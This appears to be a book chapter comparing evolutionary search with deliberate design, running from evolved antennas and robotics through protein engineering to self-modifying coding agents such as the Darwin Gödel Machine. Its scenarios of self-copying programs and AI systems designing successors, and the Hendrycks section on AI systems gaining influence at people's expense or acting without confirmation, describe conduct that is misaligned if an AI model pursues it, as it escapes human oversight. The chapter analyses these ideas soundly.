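The first evolved hardware in space was an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved it in simulation. Their program built each antenna by following a list of instructions, such as adding a length of wire or turning by some angle. It then varied the instructions and scored the results. The score depended on how well the antenna matched the radio equipment at two frequencies and how strong a signal it gave in each required direction.

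While the first evolved antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, and the antenna no longer met the requirements. The team changed the scoring and the type of antenna, and within a month had evolved and built a new one. Tests in a chamber confirmed that it worked, and the satellites launched on March 22, 2006. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas together were 93% efficient, compared with 38% for two conventionally designed antennas from a contractor. The evolved antenna took about three person-months and the conventional one about five. The team's later paper, *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, describes the performance of two of its evolved designs only as comparable to that of the contractor's.

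Engineers contributed a good deal to this success. They chose the class of antenna and how to score the designs, and they ruled out branching wires because these were hard to build precisely. Most importantly, they had an accurate simulator, because physicists understand how radio waves behave around a wire. Linden and colleagues expect evolutionary design to be useful wherever fast and accurate simulators exist.

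Ten years earlier, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit without a simulator. He used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and the circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. This is hard because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds and the circuit had no clock to time the tones. The computer loaded every candidate onto the chip and tested it for five seconds. After two to three weeks and about 250,000 tests, the circuit worked perfectly.

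Thompson then fixed the output of each cell to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they affected their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A simulator that treated the chip as digital logic would have left out these effects and misjudged the design, so pre-screening can reject good variants as well as accept bad ones.

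The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the range of about 10°C to which it had been exposed, but made mistakes when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another 100 generations of evolution restored it. A self-copying program that evolved on one machine might similarly come to depend on quirks of that machine, and its copies would then work less well on others. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures. This would take no extra time, since the chips could run in parallel.

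### Robots that leave the simulator

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs on a real robot in a laboratory and on a virtual robot in a scanned copy of the same room. The correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was 0.18. The virtual robots had learned to slide along walls when they hit them, which let them cut corners, whereas the real robot stopped. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

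By the formula above, a million simulated trials are about as useful as three real ones if the correlation is 0.18, and nearly 30,000 if it is 0.844. The higher estimate is optimistic because the researchers tuned the simulator on the programs they were comparing, and a search through a million new programs might well find another flaw like the sliding.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list many reasons simulators go wrong. Real parts bend, friction changes with speed, and a battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard, so the robot is weakest when it needs the most force. Moving from simulation to hardware can reduce a robot's performance by 24–30%, according to *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025). But Aljalbout and colleagues also report successes, including drones that trained in simulation and then beat human champions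 in races. They argue that a simulator does not have to be accurate everywhere. Some studies got better results from models that were most accurate near the best behavior.

Robot engineers also use random variation in the simulator itself, instead of in the controller being tested. They change the friction, lighting and other conditions from trial to trial so the controller cannot rely on one exact setting. This is the same idea as Thompson's ten chips.

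Newer simulators do much better than the early ones, with correlations well above the earlier 0.52. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network that generates what the robot would see next, and its scores for eight controllers correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation for success rates was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks, such as putting a spoon in a bowl, but 0.74 across all tasks. However, eight controllers is a very small sample, and correlations tend to be high when the candidates differ a lot in skill.

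### Evolving proteins and designing them

Protein engineering offers the fullest comparison of the two approaches. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and an enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. In directed evolution, biologists mutate the gene for an enzyme, screen the resulting enzymes, and mutate the genes for the best ones again. In computational design, researchers use a model to choose the sequence before anyone makes the protein. Both methods search an enormous number of possibilities. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* notes that a protein of only 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences.

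One benchmark is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction in which an enzyme removes a proton from a molecule. Early computer-designed enzymes were poor at it. *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* reports efficiencies of 0 to 200 per molar per second for them before further redesign or directed evolution. The best enzyme for this reaction came from 17 rounds of directed evolution.

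Design has since caught up a great deal. *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes* (Kamerlin, 2025) reports an efficiency of about 20,000, close to that of natural enzymes, after a computer-guided search that needed very few laboratory tests. In *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots*, researchers started with an enzyme that was already nearly as good as the product of the 17 rounds. They made just 25 variants suggested by their model, and the best was about three times as active as the original. Activity varied 50-fold across the 25, so the model was good at finding a promising group but not at picking the best variant in it. The comparison with the 17 rounds also somewhat overstates what design achieved, because the starting enzyme was itself the result of earlier engineering.

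*Protein engineering* (Ai, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) is a status report by dozens of specialists, who expect further progress to come from combining computation with laboratory experiments. They think that the field may be entering a golden age, partly because of machine learning, but that designing, screening and using proteins all remain difficult.

The most direct comparison used the same enzyme and screening equipment for both methods. In *Engineering of highly active and diverse nuclease enzymes by combining machine learning*, Thomas, Belanger and colleagues (2024) worked on an enzyme that breaks down the bacterial films on chronic wounds. One campaign used directed evolution, and in the other a model trained on earlier results chose which variants to make. Directed evolution's best variant was 12 times as active as the original enzyme, and the model's best was 19 times as active.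 The published version, *Engineering highly active nuclease enzymes with machine learning and high-throughput screening*, also reports a better hit rate for the model. A later review, *AI-Driven Enzyme Engineering*, gives the model's best result as 11-fold, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Both campaigns still relied on multiple rounds of laboratory screening.

A little knowledge also makes random variation more productive. *Using structured libraries, selection, and machine learning to rapidly explore the sequence* describes a search for variants of a glowing DNA enzyme. The researchers made random sequences that all kept the enzyme's basic folded structure, and found about 40 times as many different working sequences as the usual method of randomly mutating one working sequence. Similarly, Palmgren (2026), in *AI Redesigns Minimal CRISPR Nucleases*, reports that a team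 kept the parts of a gene-editing enzyme that seemed essential and let a model redesign most of the rest. Hundreds of the variants worked, and several outperformed the natural enzyme.

Most current methods combine design with evolutionary search. *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro* (2025) describes a model that learns from a small number of tests, suggests the next variants to test, and then learns from those results. It improved some properties up to 100-fold. This is the highest figure here, but maximum gains are hard to compare because a poor enzyme has far more room for improvement than a good one. According to *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, directed evolution often gets stuck on local peaks, and models that suggest mutations without any test data are probably most powerful when combined with directed evolution or with models that learn from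 tests. Laboratory work is still the main constraint. Arc Institute says recent machine-learning approaches need tens of thousands of measurements or five to ten rounds of testing.

### Small models as simulations of large ones

An ordinary self-copying program is best tested on a spare computer. The test runs the real code, so the results are accurate, but each trial takes as long as a real run. Training a large AI model is too expensive to do for each test, so developers train small models and extrapolate with a scaling law, a formula fitted to several small runs that predicts how a model's error falls as computing power increases.

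A single small run can mislead. Suppose training recipe A gives an error of 3.00 at the smallest size, and the error falls by 5% with each tenfold increase in computing power. Recipe B starts at 3.10 but falls by 7%. At ten times the computing power, A still has the lower error, 2.85 compared with 2.88. At 100 times, B has the lower error, 2.68 compared with 2.71. Someone who tested only the smallest size would choose A, but testing both recipes at ten times the computing power as well would show B catching up.

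Even small runs cost money, and language models can propose experiments much faster than anyone can run them, so several groups have tested whether language models can predict the results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two research ideas had worked better. The leading models of the time did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a tool for finding related papers, was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of groups of five experts scored 48.9%.

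If ideas and scores are normally distributed, 77% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75, well above the break-even point. On a small set of new, unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.41. At that level, it would be useful for choosing which experiments to run, but not for replacing them.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict the size of a change's effect rather than choose between two ideas. Language models proposed changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning problems, and five models predicted the effects of 269 of these changes. The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance, a correlation of 0.70, and correctly predicted the direction of 82% of the changes.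 At that correlation, choosing the change with the best prediction out of a million would give about as much improvement as testing nearly 1,800 changes and choosing the best. But the correlation varied a lot between problems, and each run took less than 15 minutes, so these experiments were very different from training a large model.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because when the real change is two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicts only about 1.2. This is misleading as a criticism, since any sensible forecaster who is unsure will predict less extreme results than actually occur. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who explains 49% of the variance would predict about 1.0 here. If anything, Opus 5.5's predictions are too extreme, because when it predicts a gain of one standard deviation, the average real gain is about 0.8.

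One of the changes supports doing some random testing. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was trying to make a classifier of dog breeds worse, and proposed a much stronger penalty on large weights. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29 standard deviations, but the change produced a gain of 1.00. An owner who tested only the ideas with the best predictions would have missed this gain and would not have learned that Opus 5.5 was wrong about such ideas.

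The owner can check for such errors by running some of the real tests on variants chosen at random from the whole list. If ten of the 100 tests in each round are used this way and ρ = 0.5, the expected gain falls by only about 0.03σ. After ten rounds, the owner has 100 random tests, enough to estimate the model's correlation to within about 0.1 or 0.2 and to notice if it is getting worse. This makes even completely random edits worth testing, even if none of them is an improvement.

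Records of past experiments make predictions much better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. Without any records, Claude Opus 5's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the results, almost exactly at the break-even point. With records of other experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. When the model chose three experiments out of 16, having the records meant it lost 58% less gain from missing the best one.

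The records mattered more than the choice of model. In a comparison of 13 language models, the weakest model with records predicted better than the strongest model without them. Records from other settings also helped, but less, and they can lead to wrong predictions when a simpler method uses them. One method that only looked up similar past experiments predicted a gain from switching to a variant of the Muon optimizer. The prediction was wrong because the system already used Muon.

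Predictions were least accurate where they would save the most GPU time. Experiments with the small model OLMo3-100M took about 18 GPU-hours each, and the rank correlation was 0.90 for predictions based on 320 records. Experiments that trained a larger model to write code took about 407 GPU-hours each, and the correlation was 0.62 for predictions based on only 34 records.

Predictions lose further accuracy when the small run is a stand-in for a large one. Suppose a language model's predictions correlate at 0.77 with the results of small runs, and those results correlate at 0.8 with the results of large runs. If the errors are independent, the predictions correlate with the results of large runs at 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62.

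### Predicting a better successor

An AI system that designs its own successors has to judge versions more capable than itself. It cannot predict everything such a successor would do, because if it could, it could also do those things itself, even if only slowly. It could run the successor's code, but that would mean building the successor first.

Predicting a successor's overall results is easier than predicting its individual actions. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. A system could similarly use a scaling law to forecast a successor's error rate or copying speed without knowing how it will solve any particular problem. Once the successor exists, a weaker system can also check some answers that it could not have found. For example, it can multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a given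 number.

Some evidence suggests that models mispredict the performance of the best candidates in particular. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two neural networks that predict how well robot controllers will do, using a conventional simulator as the reference. One network predicted success rates of about 67%, 69% and 67% for the three strongest controllers, whose rates in the simulator were 79%, 82% and 85%. It ranked the best of the three slightly below the other two. The other network, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight controllers correctly, so this kind of error is avoidable. The experiment didn't involve predicting a system smarter than the predictor, so it only hints at what might happen in that case.

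Some properties are hard to see in any small test. If small models trained with two different recipes both score zero on a task, the test doesn't show which recipe will make a large model good at it. A self-copying program may copy itself quickly on an empty test machine, while 1,000 of them may clog the network they share. Parasites appeared in Tierra only because many programs shared the same memory.

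Self-copying makes variants harder to test, because one may do well at first and fail later. Suppose an edit makes a program copy itself faster by leaving out the file that its offspring need to copy themselves. The program looks like an improvement in a test that counts only offspring. The owner has to count grandchildren to notice that the offspring are sterile. Longer-term effects need longer tests, as in the Avida experiment on mutation rates, where the rate that was best for the first 50 generations was far from the best later on.

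Finding rare faults requires very large tests. If a fault occurs in one copy in a million, a simulation of 1,000 copies has only a 0.1% chance of showing it. The owner would need about 3 million copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A population of 1,000 programs that each copy themselves once an hour would make that many in about four months.

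## 2022 to 2026: language models that propose the changes

Pre-screening helps an owner choose among variants but doesn't generate them. Avida and most other evolutionary searches generated variants through random edits. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the changes. These models learned from a large amount of human code and can suggest edits that make sense.

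The owner of the 1,000 self-copying programs might use a language model to improve them. A control program picks a promising version as the parent and gives it to the model along with its test results. The model writes a changed version, perhaps one that compresses a file once instead of twice. The control program runs the new version, measures how fast it copies itself and stores it in an archive. It then picks another parent from the archive and repeats the process. After a few hundred rounds, the owner installs the best version. This method still uses selection, as an evolutionary search does, but the changes are directed rather than random.

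The systems researchers have built this way improve programs or agents under outside control, and none spreads by itself. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the language model in such a loop is "the mutation operator, not the entity that reproduces".

### From random edits to informed ones

The idea goes back to *Evolution through Large Models*, a 2022 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues that used language models as what *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls "intelligent mutation operators". Lehman's group compared a language model's edits with random ones on a small program that checks whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. They put between one and five bugs into the program and counted how often a single edit fixed them all. Random edits became exponentially less successful with each extra bug and never fixed all five. The language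 model could change several places at once, and its success rate fell noticeably only at the fifth bug.

The success rate of blind variation should fall exponentially with the number of repairs needed, because the chances of the separate repairs multiply. A model that recognizes what the program should compute can make the second repair almost as easily as the first. A language model can therefore cross some fitness valleys in one step, like the engineer who changed all the pipes and fittings in one revision of the drawings.

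Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023. People wrote most of a program, and the language model repeatedly rewrote one short function in it. FunSearch found a larger cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, which the same company announced in 2025, edits whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 and improved several mathematical bounds.

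People still did much of the design. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, note that AlphaEvolve's developers sometimes put their own ideas into the code to help the system find better ways of multiplying matrices. In a later study of 67 problems, telling the system about a relevant theorem could determine whether it found an improvement or got stuck.

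Most of AlphaEvolve's successors change how the loop picks parents or what it shows the model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes several. ShinkaEvolve rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, GEPA has the model write down lessons, and EvoX changes its search strategy during the run. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks for several different programs in one response, so the instructions don't have to be repeated. If the instructions take 10,000 tokens (word fragments) and each program takes 1,000, four separate requests use 44,000 tokens, while one request for four programs uses 14,000. The drawback is that the model writes all four without feedback on how any of them performs.

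### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model instructions, lets it open and edit files, and determines when it has finished. The agent can edit this code too.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the strictest form of the idea in *Goedel Machines* (2003), a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs can't be found in practice for realistic changes. For example, whether a new search tool helps an agent depends on how the language model uses it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

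Their system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the parent's record on a task that it failed and describes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to a copy of its own code. If the resulting agent can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's. An agent that solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

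$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor favors agents with high scores, and the second favors agents with few children. For example, an agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has no children is 2.7 times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 50% and has four children. Every agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent unless it solves all its tasks.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The full-set figures are the better estimate, because the best agent's score on the tasks used to select it is usually too high. An engineer might have suggested many of the improvements, such as replacing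 a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the improved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. But with the same model, the agent from the Polyglot search solved only 36.8% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 35.6% for the original, so the gains from that search were mostly specific to one model.

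To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang's team removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: the parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

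Removing the archive hurt performance by far the most. But that version also lost nearly all selection, because it built on the newest working agent even if the last edit had made that agent worse. This left little but the transmission term in Price's equation, and the scores barely changed. So the language model's edits seem to have had roughly zero effect on average, and the full system improved because it could keep the good edits and undo the bad ones. Random edits would have done worse, since their average effect is negative.

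The greedy version still uses selection but keeps only the current best agent. It achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The other third apparently came from building on agents that were not the best at the time. The final SWE-bench agent's lineage includes two drops in score, so it crossed small fitness valleys, as the Avida programs did while evolving EQU.

A version without self-modification gained about 60% as much as the full system. Only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Agents that had become better at repairing other people's programs were evidently also better at changing their own code.

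These differences are less certain than they look in the table. Eight percentage points on 50 tasks is only four tasks. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3. The versions also had unequal budgets. A full run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so the full system was probably more expensive mainly because more of its agents worked well enough to test. With another $12,000, the version without self-modification might have closed part of the gap, though its progress had already slowed.

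### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks can still produce weak descendants. Its code may be so tangled that almost any edit breaks it, while a weaker agent's code may be tidy and easy to extend. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents' test scores predict the quality of their descendants. For the score that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses, the correlation with the best result among an agent's descendants was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

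Their own system therefore judges an agent by its whole lineage, which they call a clade after the term that the biologist Julian Huxley used. It estimates an agent's promise as

$$\frac{\text{tests that the agent and its descendants passed}}{\text{tests that the agent and its descendants took}}$$

Suppose agent A passed 10 of 20 tests and its two children passed 5 and 4. Agent B passed 8, but its two children passed 9 each. A greedy system would edit A again because A has the highest individual score. But A's lineage passed 32% of its tests and B's passed 43%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B. In the experiments, the lineage pass rate had a correlation of 0.78 with later results on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

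Because the system pools the test results of related agents, it also needs only a few tests per agent. Under its rule for when to create a new agent, 800 tests are enough for about 55 agents, at about 15 each. If every agent took 60 tests, as working agents do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

The system chooses the parent partly at random. For each agent, it draws a plausible success rate from a range that is narrower the more tests the agent's lineage has taken. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Chance therefore affects which lineages get another try, but not what the edit is. The range also narrows towards the end of the budget, when there is no longer time to benefit from exploring.

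Wang's group also proved that a system that knew every agent's true prospects, instead of estimating them, could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's quality matters. That is reasonable for a laboratory search, where a bad intermediate version does no harm, but not for a free-running replicator, because every intermediate version would have to survive and reproduce before a better one could appear.

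In one comparison, each system had 800 tests and started from an agent that solved 40.0% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. An earlier system, SICA, reached 50.0% before repeated errors stopped it. In SICA, the best agent so far always makes the next change (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine's reduction in computation is more convincing than its higher score. It used 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, and on Polyglot they used 347 and 2,385. Part of this reduction came from better scheduling rather than better choices of parents.

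In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the search roughly matched human engineers. Its best agent solved 40.1% of 207 tasks that the search had not used, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, which people designed, solved 39.6% with the same language model. On a set of 300 tasks that included some the search had used, the search raised the score from 44.0% to 49.0%. Replacing GPT-5-mini with the larger GPT-5, which people had designed and trained, then raised the score to 57%, a bigger gain than the search had produced.

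People fixed the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, but later systems let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent extends its own tools during a task. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the tests evolve along with the agents. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) is another coding agent in the same family.

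Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, whose paper on quines also reviews these systems, doubt that any of them can keep improving on its own. They note that most of these loops soon stop making progress, and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests that people wrote. This objection is weaker for copying speed than for usefulness. Counting copies would always be a way to test a self-copying program's fitness, but people would still have to judge whether it was doing its job.

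### How much does the evolutionary part contribute?

A language model that writes good code might find a good solution without any evolution, given enough attempts. Gideoni and his coauthors tested this with two simple methods. In repeated sampling, the model writes many programs independently, and the best one is kept. In sequential revision, the model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. Neither method uses scores to choose which programs to build on. The table shows how often each method matched or beat a more elaborate system with the same budget.

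| Problems | Evolutionary system | Budget per problem | Repeated sampling | Sequential revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Difficult optimization problems | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Overall, a model that revised its own work did slightly better than the purpose-built systems, and independent attempts were often sufficient. In another test, which involved designing agents for mathematics questions, ShinkaEvolve and repeated sampling performed indistinguishably. Both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

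Several of the mathematical problems were poor tests of search because all the methods reached nearly the same answer. On one of them, the uncertainty inequality, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first. Expert hints also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them.

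Evolution may do better on problems where a solution has to grow step by step. In the "kissing number" problem, the goal is to fit as many spheres as possible around a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this comparison doesn't show how much evolution contributed.

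*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a clearer result in evolution's favor. It compares repeated sampling with evolution for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its services. Both methods used the same model and 64 proposals each. Repeated sampling gained little after the first few attempts. Evolution, which used 16 proposals for a first generation and the rest for 12 rounds of four edits, kept improving to the end.

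A rough calculation shows how both results can be right. If independent proposals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 16 is typically 1.8σ above average and the best of 64 is only 2.3σ above it. Suppose instead that after the first 16, the model makes 12 rounds of four edits, each time to the best program so far. If the edits are on average as good as their parent, with a standard deviation of 0.2σ, the final program will be about 4.3σ above average. But if the average edit makes the program worse by 0.2σ, the final program will be only about 2.5σ above average, and evolution's advantage nearly disappears. So a search gains from building on its best results when the typical edit does little harm. Random edits rarely meet that condition, which is why informed edits and evolution work well together.

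Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 such searches, each lasting 100 rounds. The best program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical problems, and four on programming contests. Most rounds went into dead-end branches. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five rounds before. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the code, but edits that added an outside library, made the program more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score.

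Adjusting the numbers in a program doesn't require a language model. The researchers took intermediate programs from evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numbers with a standard optimization method, using just 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the final result of the whole run. In one case, the run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. It therefore seems sensible to use a language model to change a program's structure and a method that uses fewer resources to tune its numbers.

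Selection also produced some misleading scores, as it had in earlier searches. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, where another system gained 1,606. An owner who measured copying speed on only a few machines could be misled in the same way.

### Mutations that learn from selection

A search that keeps restoring code it has deleted learns little from its history. Some searches learn from their history without a language model. An estimation-of-distribution algorithm, for example, generates a sample of designs, selects the better ones, estimates a probability distribution that could have produced them, and draws the next sample from that distribution.

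Suppose a program works well only if two of its settings match, so half of the better programs have both settings on and half have both off. An algorithm that models each setting separately learns only that each is on half the time, and half of its new programs will have a mismatch. If it models combinations instead, it learns that the settings go together, and almost all of its new programs will match.

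*An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution* (Vasylenko and Livnat, 2026) uses an algorithm of the second kind to argue that biologists have overlooked the possibility that mutation could be neither blind nor Lamarckian. Past selection has shaped the probabilities of the algorithm's changes, but nothing examines the present environment to work out what would help, as Lamarckian mutation would require. This is directed variation but not design, because the probabilities reflect which combinations have done well but not why they did.

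Vasylenko and Livnat don't claim that the method is better than existing evolutionary algorithms. They think something similar happens in nature, and cite a finding that the hemoglobin mutation that protects against malaria arises more often in sub-Saharan Africans than in northern Europeans. Their simulation doesn't represent mutation in real cells, so it shows that such a process is coherent, but not that it explains this finding.

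Language models learned from code that people had chosen to keep, so the changes they propose owe much to earlier selection by programmers. A model is also designing when it reasons about why the program it is changing is slow.

Any learned distribution can become too narrow. If all the successful programs have a certain setting on, the algorithm will stop proposing programs with it off, even if conditions later change. The owner can prevent this by keeping every probability between 1% and 99%. If 20 settings had all reached those limits, about 18% of new copies would differ from the favored version in at least one setting. This form of controlled drift takes few resources, and it is most useful when nobody knows whether what past selection favored still works.

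### AI as a deliberate researcher

Evolutionary loops run many tests, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the tests probably accounted for most of the cost. A designer who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. If language models get better at choosing experiments, a smaller share of the budget should go to random edits, because random edits do not become better targeted over time.

A well-chosen project can still fail in execution. Suppose that redesigning a self-copying program takes five consecutive tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. An agent that does all five without checking anything will succeed about 3% of the time. If it can test each step and retry after a failure, it will need an average of 10 attempts across the five tasks, provided that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. So even a deliberate designer with this success rate needs variation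 and selection within the project.

Deciding which projects are worthwhile is a different skill from choosing experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experienced researchers had already judged. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. A model like this would be a weak judge of which successors to build if the aim were to match these researchers' preferences, but those preferences don't measure results. In the test by Wen and colleagues, groups of experts did no better than chance at identifying which research idea had worked.

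## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether designed AI lineages still evolve

In systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes the changes, but people decide what counts as success. Commercial AI systems also depend on customers choosing to adopt them, which their developers do not control. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether this customer choice amounts to natural selection, even when engineers design every version. If it does, good design might only speed up changes that selection would have produced anyway.

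### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among AI systems is natural selection. He relied on Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Designed systems can also meet these conditions.

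Hendrycks expected the result to be selfish AI. In nature, altruism evolves mainly when it helps relatives or when others repay it, and he doubted that either condition would hold for very advanced AI systems. To beat their rivals, companies and governments would adopt the most effective systems and hand over more and more decisions to them. For example, if ten companies sell mail-sorting programs, those whose programs never ask for confirmation may win most of the customers. In a few years, most programs in use would act without confirmation, even though each company had designed its own carefully.

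*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AI systems' influence at people's expense. An AI system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors is selfish in this sense, regardless of what anyone intended.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many docile and obedient animals. They think Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

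Boudry and Friederich use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The table applies this framework to AI development and adds some other dimensions they discuss. They leave the second and third rows open for AI, so those entries are based on how companies build and sell models.

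| Dimension | Clearly Darwinian evolution | AI development by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High, with occasional errors | Exact copies, with changes mostly in new versions |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Fairly smooth | Rough for program code, smoother for model weights |
| Reasons for success | The individual's own characteristics | Quality, but also price and advertising |
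| Route of inheritance | From one or a few parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Source of variants | Blind | Mostly deliberate |
| Choice among variants | Blind | Mostly deliberate |

Copying can be too accurate for evolution, which needs variation. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they multiply without varying. They also criticize Hendrycks for not saying whether the variation in AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers.

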